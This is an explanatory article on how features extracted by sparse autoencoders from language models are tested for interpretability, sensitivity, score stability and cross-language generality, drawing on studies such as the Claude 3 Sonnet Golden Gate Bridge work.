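# What Makes a Good Feature: Testing the Units Extracted from Neural Networks for Interpretability, Generality and Causal Effect

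## What extracted features are and what is asked of them

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining what happens inside it. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and hardly any of those numbers means anything to a person on its own. Since about 2023, much of the field has therefore worked with features, which are units that a second, smaller network learns from the model's internal activity. Ideally, a feature stands for one concept that a person could name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the past tense, or a bug in a piece of code. Researchers have to test whether a particular feature does stand for one concept and whether the model uses it.

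### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers (thousands in a large model) that holds what the model has computed about that token so far. Each layer adds its results to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Layers contain neurons, simple units that each output a single number.

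Interpreting a network one neuron at a time, by looking at which texts make each neuron fire, mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron fires for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to one coherent concept monosemantic.

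The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It rests on the earlier linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and that the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that for any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the number of directions whose pairwise overlap stays below ε grows exponentially with ε²n. These directions don't need careful arrangement, because the typical overlap between two random directions shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes. With 10,000 dimensions, it is around 0.01.

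Representing more concepts than a vector has dimensions causes interference. For example, five concepts can be represented by directions in a plane, spaced evenly like the points of a pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. If two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, reading the first one's strength from the vector gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. This does little harm if the two seldom occur together.

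Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions, accepting some interference between them. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent from most inputs, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions. This depended on a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so filters out small amounts of noise. A purely linear version of the network never learned to store the extra features.

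These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Four years later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives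 a lower loss. This example and their own failed attempts persuaded the team that training language models to have monosemantic neurons would not work, and that it was better to extract the features after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

The tool for pulling them out is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network whose task is to rebuild the model's activation vectors from a few active features chosen out of a large set. That set is its dictionary. For an activation vector x and a dictionary of F features, the encoder computes how active each feature is:

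$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, to get a reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here w_i and b_i are the encoder's weights and bias for feature i, d_i is the feature's direction in the model's activation space, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all of them to make the following loss small:

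$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The penalty includes the factor ‖d_i‖ because the network could otherwise avoid it by making activations tiny and directions long. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. A high λ gives few active features and a poorer reconstruction, and a low λ does the opposite (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

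A case small enough to do by hand shows why the penalty matters. Let activations have two numbers and let the dictionary have three features, with directions 120° apart:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

In this example, the encoder uses the same vectors as weights, the biases are zero, and λ = 0.1. The input is x = (1, 0), an activation in which only concept 1 is present. The three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into activations of 1, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is exact and the loss is 0.1. But because the three directions sum to zero, activations of 2, 1 and 1 would also rebuild (1, 0) exactly, as would infinitely many other combinations. These combinations differ only in the penalty, which raises the loss to 0.4 for activations of 2, 1 and 1.

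When concepts 1 and 2 are both present, x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder picks out the right two features, but at half their strength, so the squared error is 0.25. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the error on this input but introduce one on the previous input. This is interference again, and it adds little to the average error only if the concepts rarely occur together.

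The penalty also makes activations too small. In the first input, lowering the activation of feature 1 from 1 to 0.95 increases the error by 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training pushes the activation below its correct value. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs avoid it by replacing the penalty, for instance with a rule that keeps only the k strongest features on each token.

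Two close relatives of the SAE turn up in the literature. A transcoder takes the input of a layer and learns to predict that layer's output, so its features describe what the layer computes. A crosscoder learns one shared dictionary for several layers, or several models, at once. Most of the tests apply to all three, and they lean on four terms:

- L0 is the average number of features active on one token.
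- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the reconstruction reproduces.
- Ablation means setting a feature's activation to zero while the model runs, to see what changes in its output.
- Steering, or clamping, means forcing a feature's activation to some chosen value, often one far above its normal range.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had worked on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and it was an open question whether their method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The study is old by the field's standards, but researchers still argue with it.

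The researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the layers of neurons that feed it, so working on it takes less compute, and the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The training data was text only and included none of the chat-formatted dialogue on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model.

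All three dictionaries gave very sparse descriptions, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token, but their reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Many features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the team counted these as dead. They made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the "34 million" dictionary with around 12 million working features.

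To test whether the features simply duplicated individual neurons, Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) takes the study as direct evidence of superposition, because if a model has millions of interpretable features and far fewer dimensions, features must share dimensions. This is partly right, but the raw count proves little, because whoever trains an SAE chooses the dictionary size in advance. A dictionary of 34 million directions has more directions than dimensions whatever the model is like. Better evidence is the number of those directions that are meaningful and distinct from one another. The directions are also not all nearly at right angles. Templeton and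 colleagues found that features with similar directions tend to have related meanings, as with Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such overlap carries information about how concepts relate, so not all of it should be treated as noise.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The study's best-known result is a feature from the largest dictionary whose strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations spread to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and assorted monuments. A second language model scored how well the texts matched the proposed description on a four-point scale, and the texts with strong activations scored high. This is evidence of specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature fires. However, Templeton and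 colleagues chose this feature because its meaning is straightforward, and they warn that it does not represent the dictionary as a whole.

Sensitivity, conversely, is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. The team found this much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. As a basic check, they took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every sentence, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. The check used only a handful of sentences, and because each one names the bridge, it has little bearing on passages that describe the bridge without naming it.

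The feature also fires on pictures of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts both images and text, but the SAE was trained without any activations from images. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Some features fire on almost any image, so the researchers also discarded those that were active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature ranked highest among the rest.

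The evidence so far concerns what makes the feature fire, and a feature could fire reliably for the bridge without affecting the model's behavior. To test whether this one had an effect, the team clamped it to 10 times its highest observed value at every token, leaving unchanged the part of each activation vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Anthropic reported in a summary for general readers that the altered model, when asked about its physical form, answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of its usual reply that it is an AI and has no physical form. It also brought up the bridge in answers to almost any question.

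The steering result is informative as well as comical. The researchers wrote their description from texts on which the feature was active, then intervened on prompts where it was not. The SAE's loss also contains no term for the model's output, translation or pictures, so each of these tests could have failed. The weakness is the size of the intervention. The model never produces a value ten times the maximum by itself, and the team found that interesting effects typically required going outside the normal range. They suspect this is because a concept ordinarily activates several related features together, while clamping changes only one.

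Another of their observations fits that suspicion. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge feature is the most active, followed closely by features for the word "bridge" in various languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" as part of a proper name, and famous landmarks. So even in the showpiece example, the concept is spread across several features.

### The requirements, and why they depend on the use

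Bricken and colleagues had already set out in 2023 what would make a set of features useful. People should be able to describe when each feature is active, in a way that holds up on varied data. They should be able to describe its effects on later computation, and those effects should agree with the description. And the features together should account for a good part of what the layer does. The tests on the bridge feature follow this list closely, except that they make the demand for varied data into a requirement of its own. Stated in general terms, researchers ask for the following:

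- Interpretability. A short description predicts when the feature fires, with both good specificity and good sensitivity.
- Generality. The feature responds to the concept in whatever form it arrives: another language, a picture, a concrete instance or an abstract discussion. One feature in the Claude study fires both on code with security holes and on prose about security holes.
- Causal effect. Changing the feature's activation changes the model's output in the way the description would lead one to expect, and preferably changes nothing else.
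- A sound set. The dictionary as a whole covers what the layer represents, without duplicates, dead features or a crowd of active features on every token.

The last item does not follow from the others, because a dictionary could consist entirely of clear, well-behaved features and still miss half of what the model knows. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) derive five criteria for the set of features. They regard these criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on what later layers do with the features. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model actually uses, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against one directly. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models consist of features in any deep sense or whether features are only a convenient way of describing them.

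How much each requirement matters depends on what someone wants the features for.

Features can be used to explain why a model gave a certain answer. Zhang and Wang use the example of a syllogism about Socrates. Tracing the conclusion back to the token "Socrates" doesn't show whether the model relied on the word itself, the fact that it is a name, its role in the logic or just the capital letter. Features are supposed to separate these possibilities, which they can do only if each feature is monosemantic. They must also take part in the computation, and few enough of them must be active for a person to follow the explanation. Coverage matters a great deal too, since the real cause could be in the third of the variance that the dictionary fails to reproduce. It hardly matters for this purpose whether the features also work on photographs.

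Detection has different requirements. To detect a model deceiving its user, for example, one needs a feature that fires whenever deception occurs, in any language or form, and seldom otherwise. Sensitivity and generality matter most. The other features in the dictionary can be poor, and the feature itself needs no causal effect as long as it tracks deception reliably.

Concepts can also be detected with a linear probe, a simpler tool that is trained as a classifier on labelled examples of one concept. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points to growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than such linear baselines. But Templeton and colleagues argue that a probe needs a dataset for every concept, and that someone has to think of the concept beforehand. They cite a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked inside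 it for "black piece here" and "white piece here", but the network instead represented pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. A method that starts without labels would not have built in that wrong assumption. If this is right, features are useful mainly when nobody yet knows what to look for, and a probe is the better choice for a known concept with plenty of labelled examples.

A feature's usefulness for control depends on its effect on the output and how narrow that effect is. According to Shu and colleagues, descriptions based on the words a feature promotes in the output show more promise for controlling a model than descriptions based on the texts that activate it. Adding a behaviour may take only one feature with a strong effect, but removing something is harder. Anthropic hoped that features might one day make it possible to remove dangerous subject matter from a model altogether,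 which would take more than one good feature. For example, ablating only the bridge feature to make Claude 3 Sonnet forget the Golden Gate Bridge would leave the other four features from that phrase in place.

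## Whether a description predicts when a feature fires

Templeton and colleagues studied the Golden Gate Bridge feature closely, but nobody can read the activating texts of millions of features. Researchers therefore have one language model write a short description of each feature and a second model test whether the description predicts when the feature fires. If a feature stands for references to the bridge, then anyone who knows only that description should be able to predict whether the feature fires on a new text. This procedure is called automated interpretability, and the accuracy of the predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score.

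### From activating text to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, first proposed the procedure for neurons. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Others soon applied it to SAE features, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version that works as follows:

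1. Run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires, mark the tokens that activate it and note how strongly.
3. Show these passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
4. Give the description to another model, the scorer, along with new passages, and have it predict where the feature fires.
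5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

One feature fires in phrases such as "will return to" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer said it fires on prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. The scorer then had to distinguish new phrases of this sort from unrelated ones.

The choice of text affects which features can be described, because a feature that never fires in the text cannot get a description. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired in their 10 million tokens. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired.

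Research groups differ mainly in what they ask the scorer to predict. Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which the scorer estimates the activation on every token and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the true activations. This takes a lot of computation, and Paulo and colleagues argue that much of it is wasted on SAE features. Such a feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so the scorer mostly has to predict whether it fires at all. They proposed simpler yes-or-no tests, including detection and fuzzing. The costs below are for 100 passages per feature with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The last column gives the rank correlation with human ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts.

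| Test | What the scorer predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the ones on which it fires | $676 | 0.69 |

A description can score well on detection by naming the right kind of passage, even if it is wrong about which word activates the feature. Fuzzing can instead give a high score to a description that names the right words but ignores their context. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. They also found features that have no simple description in terms of the texts that activate them and are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output.

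### Why a high score is easy to get

A description can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case in which the feature fires, but also many in which it doesn't. The description "stop after don't" is correct where it applies but misses the cases with "won't".

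How much a test penalises each mistake depends on which texts it includes, and this is a serious problem because features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 1 token in 10,000, or 1,000 tokens in a sample of 10 million. The explainer has described it as "chess", and 4,000 tokens in the sample belong to passages about chess.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About chess | 900 | 3,100 | 4,000 |
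| Not about chess | 100 | 9,995,900 | 9,996,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The text is about chess in 900 of the 1,000 cases where the feature fires, so specificity is 90%. The feature fires in 900 of the 4,000 cases where the text is about chess, so sensitivity is 22.5%. Papers that treat the description as the predictor call the first number recall and the second precision, which makes it easy to misread results when comparing papers.

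Plain accuracy is useless here. Predictions from the description "chess" are right on 99.97% of tokens, but an empty description that never predicts firing is right on 99.99%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rate on tokens where the feature fires (90%) and on tokens where it is silent (99.97%), which gives 95%. This score is high even though more than three-quarters of the description's predictions of firing are wrong, because the 3,100 false predictions are a tiny fraction of the ten million silent tokens.

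If a researcher tests the description on 100 tokens where the feature fires and 100 randomly chosen silent ones, there is about a 97% chance that none of the silent tokens is about chess. In that case, the description is right about 90 of the firing tokens and all of the silent ones, so its precision appears to be 100% instead of 22.5%. Drawing whole passages of 32 tokens helps a little, but at most about one silent passage in a hundred would contain a chess token. To find the false positives, the researcher has to search for chess passages and check whether the feature fires on them.

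Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the neuron descriptions of Bills and colleagues, who had scored each description on only ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of all neurons reached. For each neuron, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, and put these into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and checked whether that text fitted the description.

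On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the texts that fitted its description, and the description covered only 50% of the texts on which the neuron fired. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday. Across these 300 neurons, the original scores had almost no correlation with the results (−0.1), partly because all the scores were between 0.8 and 1. The error rates don't apply to SAE features, because they were measured on neurons, which are often polysemantic, but the flaw in the scoring does, because it comes from how the test texts were chosen. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests need a better way of choosing passages where a feature doesn't fire.

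### Specificity, weak activations and neurons

The four-point scale that Templeton and colleagues applied to the bridge feature measures specificity more directly. They gave Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, texts on which a feature fired, with the activating words highlighted, and had it rate each one:

- 0 if the feature's description has nothing to do with the text.
- 1 if it relates to the text only vaguely, or to a part away from the highlighted words.
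- 2 if it relates loosely to the highlighted words, or to the text near them.
- 3 if it cleanly identifies what is highlighted.

They did this for about 1,000 activations each of the bridge feature and three others, for brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For all four, ratings fell as activations weakened. The transit feature, for example, fires weakly on mechanics' instructions about which holes to put parts through. The test covers only texts on which the feature fires, so it does not measure sensitivity.

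The researchers offer several possible reasons for the vagueness of weak activations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present. The feature may fire strongly on central examples of a concept and weakly on related ones, as the bridge feature does on other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or features with overlapping directions may interfere with one another. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low activations. The ratings can't be used to tell which explanation is right, which matters because weak activations are useful information if they reflect confidence but noise if they come from interference.

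Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about weak, less specific activations, because the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They note that setting the weakest activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. Weak activations also matter less when they make up a small share of a feature's total activation.

The raters are less dependable on borderline texts. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared several models as raters on a three-point scale, using GPT-4o's ratings as the reference. The smaller GPT-4o mini agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the description, 79% of those it rated as clear examples, and only 45% of those it rated as partial matches. Many of the texts that weakly activate a feature are partial matches, so some of the apparent loss of specificity could depend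 on which model does the rating.

Templeton and colleagues had picked these four features by hand, so for a fairer sample they compared 100 random features from their smallest dictionary with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote the descriptions and then used them to predict activations on new text. The features scored significantly higher than the neurons on average and also did better on the specificity rubric. The researchers also read the texts that activated 50 features and 50 neurons, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

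Features do not seem to outscore neurons merely by copying the more readable ones. Correlations between features and neurons are low, and the researchers saw almost no resemblance in meaning when they inspected features alongside their best-matching neurons. Paulo and colleagues also found that features scored better than neurons on their tests, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. Neurons are a weak baseline, though, and random baselines are a stricter comparison.

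### Illusions from the strongest examples

Many descriptions are based only on a feature's strongest activations, which can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. The pattern in these sentences differed between datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples were about the meanings of songs, including one by Johnny Cash. In Wikipedia, most began with a date and described a historical event, and in novels they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Someone who saw only the Quora examples could easily have concluded that the neuron stood for song titles.

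Annotators then judged whether sets of ten sentences had something in common, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activation space, which there was no reason to think meaningful. Across four text collections, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

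Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the space. Sentences with related meanings lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences that extend furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, and to share something for that reason alone. A coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a unit stands for what they share, unless the same pattern appears in other kinds of text. Similarly, OpenAI conceded in a summary of the GPT-4 work, published under the same title, that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they only describe a correlation.

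The experiment used BERT's neurons and its vectors for whole sentences, so it doesn't show that SAE features are equally misleading. But Paulo and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in SAE features. They compared descriptions written from the strongest examples with descriptions written from examples across the full range of activations. Those from the strongest examples were more concise and better for ruling out texts where the feature didn't fire, but they were worse for identifying texts where it fired weakly, and they scored lower overall. Some of the descriptions from the wider sample were too broad to mean much. Testing only on the strongest examples would not reveal the difference, because the description would be tested on the same part of the range it was written from.

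### Faults in the description and faults in the feature

The chess feature did not fire on 3,100 of the 4,000 tokens about chess, and the counts don't show why. Perhaps it is a feature for chess openings and the missed tokens are about endgames and tournaments, in which case a better description would solve the problem. Or perhaps the misses are scattered over every kind of chess passage. The feature itself would then be unreliable, and rewording the description would not help.

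Puri and colleagues designed FADE to tell such cases apart. It gives a feature and its description separate scores for several properties:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts from the description alone, and the score is higher the more reliably they activate the feature more strongly than random texts do. If p is the chance that a written text produces the stronger activation, the score is |2p − 1|, which is 0 when the two are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate completely.
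- Responsiveness: the same formula, but with natural texts that a language model has rated as containing the concept or not.
- Purity: whether the strongest activations on natural text belong only to the described concept, measured by precision averaged over all possible thresholds.

FADE also scores faithfulness, which concerns the feature's effect on the model's output. Comparing the scores can help show whether the fault is in the description or the feature. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but was described only as "belt". Sentences written about belts did not activate it reliably, so clarity was low. The texts that did activate it contained a belt of some sort, so responsiveness and purity were high, and the fault was in the wording of the description. Another feature had a description that caught its main concept, but unrelated texts activated it too. Its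 low purity marked it as polysemantic. This is a fault in the feature unless the description can be extended to cover everything the feature responds to.

Puri and colleagues applied the scores to random neurons and SAE features from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, and described them all by the same method. The averages were:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
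| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The features from the smaller dictionary had higher purity than the neurons, but they were harder to describe precisely enough that new text written from the description would activate them. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts so finely that the explainer can't put the distinctions into words. The descriptions themselves are part of the problem. For the smaller dictionary, those on Neuronpedia had a clarity of only 0.43, and new descriptions raised this to 0.57 without any change to the SAE. Puri and colleagues also found that choosing neuron descriptions by their simulation score helps little. In a set from Llama 3.1 8B, the top 10% by that score were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and worse in purity.

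These results seem to conflict with those of Paulo and colleagues, who found that dictionaries with more features score higher. The difference may come from the tests. Detection and fuzzing seldom include text that fits a broad description but doesn't activate the narrow feature it describes, whereas a model that writes text from such a description produces examples like this all the time.

### Testing sensitivity without a description

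Low clarity can still come from either an imprecise description or a feature that fails to fire when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, ruled out the first cause by not using descriptions. For each feature, they collected 15 short snippets on which it fired, mostly from its strongest activations. They then asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten new texts that kept what the snippets had in common and varied only in the ways the snippets varied. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. For a feature that fires on "under someone's belt", GPT-4.1 mini would write new sentences with that expression, so a careless label such as "belt" could not affect the score. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

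The team tested features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Most of the features tested from a dictionary of a million had high sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the usual automated interpretability score. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

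Most of these failures were due to the features, not to bad imitations written by the language model. Raters compared the new texts with each feature's real snippets, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the real ones, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The extreme cases deserve more caution. Eight features with high interpretability scores fired on none of their new texts, but for three of them, the researchers say the cause may be that the texts began with the critical words, so the model had no context before them.

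Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those of a million. The decline also appeared in seven SAE designs, including one meant to solve problems with larger dictionaries. At a given size, dictionaries with a higher L0 had more sensitive features. One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to fire because a narrower one, such as "algebra", fires instead.

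The averages are probably too favourable, because the test excluded many features. The team dropped any that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets from 2 million tokens, which rules out most features that fire on fewer than about 1 token in 130,000. They also dropped features that often failed to fire when a passage was cut to a short snippet, so that lost context would not count as poor sensitivity. Together these rules excluded 51% of features from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% from the million-feature ones, leaving common features that need little context. And since the model imitates the snippets it is given, the test can't show whether a feature also responds to forms of its concept that are missing from those snippets.

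### How stable the scores are

A well-designed test still has to give roughly the same score when it is repeated. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this by scoring the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the description, or the description's wording. The features came from SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. The tests were simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity score from FADE.

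Stability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the test is repeated, and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. When only the set of examples changed, detection reached 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and simulation was about zero on both. Rewording the description affected these two tests much less, with values above 0.8. Fuzzing reached only about 0.25 after rewording, so it seems to depend heavily on phrasing. Yet fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the earlier work, which suggests that a single good match with human judgement is not enough to recommend a test.

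Most of this does not show up in average scores. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But when the researchers ranked features by simulation, detection or purity on two samples from the same collection, the two top tens overlapped about as little as chance would predict. Using such a list to choose features for closer study is therefore close to choosing at random.

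The result is less damning than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the measure compares features with one another, so even modest noise gives a low value if most features are about equally easy to describe. Second, each text collection held only 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), whereas Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. A feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000 would have only about 32 activations in each collection. Larger samples might well give steadier scores, although the study didn't test this.

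Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and reporting how closely the results agree. Comparing the descriptions cannot replace this check, because the descriptions stayed similar in meaning even when the scores changed a great deal.

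## Whether a feature responds to the same concept in different languages

A feature that stands for a concept, not just a word, should fire on that concept in any language the model can read. Translation can test this because it changes nearly every token in a text but keeps most of the meaning. The sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues could not check it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed a small translation test, and later studies have tested whole dictionaries of features.

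### Overlap between translations

In the basic test, researchers run a text and its translation through the model and record which features fire anywhere in each. They measure the overlap by dividing the number of features that fire in both by the number that fire in either, a ratio called intersection over union, or Jaccard similarity. Some features fire on almost any text, so researchers also need a baseline from unrelated texts in the same two languages.

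Suppose ten features fire on an English paragraph about glaciers, ten on its French translation, and ten on a French paragraph about tax law:

| English paragraph compared with | Fire in both | Fire in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its French translation | 6 | 14 | 0.43 |
| The French paragraph on tax law | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |

The overlap of 0.43 is evidence of shared meaning only because it is well above 0.11. The ratio also depends on how many features fire on each text. If all ten English features fired on the French translation along with ten others, the overlap would be only 0.5.

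In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and on a smaller model for comparison. Their 30 million features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the input of each layer and predicts the output of that layer and all later ones. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and computed the overlap for each layer.

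Features near the beginning and end of both models were highly language-specific, while those in the middle overlapped much more between languages. This fits the idea that the first layers assemble tokens into words and the last layers turn the result back into tokens, since both processes differ between languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, especially for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, where shared spelling can explain very little of the overlap. However, two models are weak evidence that overlap increases with model size.

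### Features that belong to one language

The opposite measure looks for features that fire in one language and seldom in others. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted a method for neurons and named the result SAE-LAPE. For each feature, let p_k be the share of tokens in language k on which it fires. Dividing each p_k by the sum over all languages gives q_k, and the score is the entropy of these values:

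$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

A feature that fires on 40% of French tokens, 5% of Spanish and 5% of English has q values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.64. If it fired equally often in all three languages, the entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10. Low entropy therefore means the feature fires mostly in a few languages.

Andrylie and colleagues also applied thresholds, keeping only features that fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. They called a feature language-specific if its firing rate in every other language was less than half its highest rate. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, this left 540 of about two million features across 15 languages. The count excludes rarer features, such as one for a particular French idiom, because they fall below the thresholds.

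Most of the 540 features were in the middle and late layers. Features shared by at least nine of the 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

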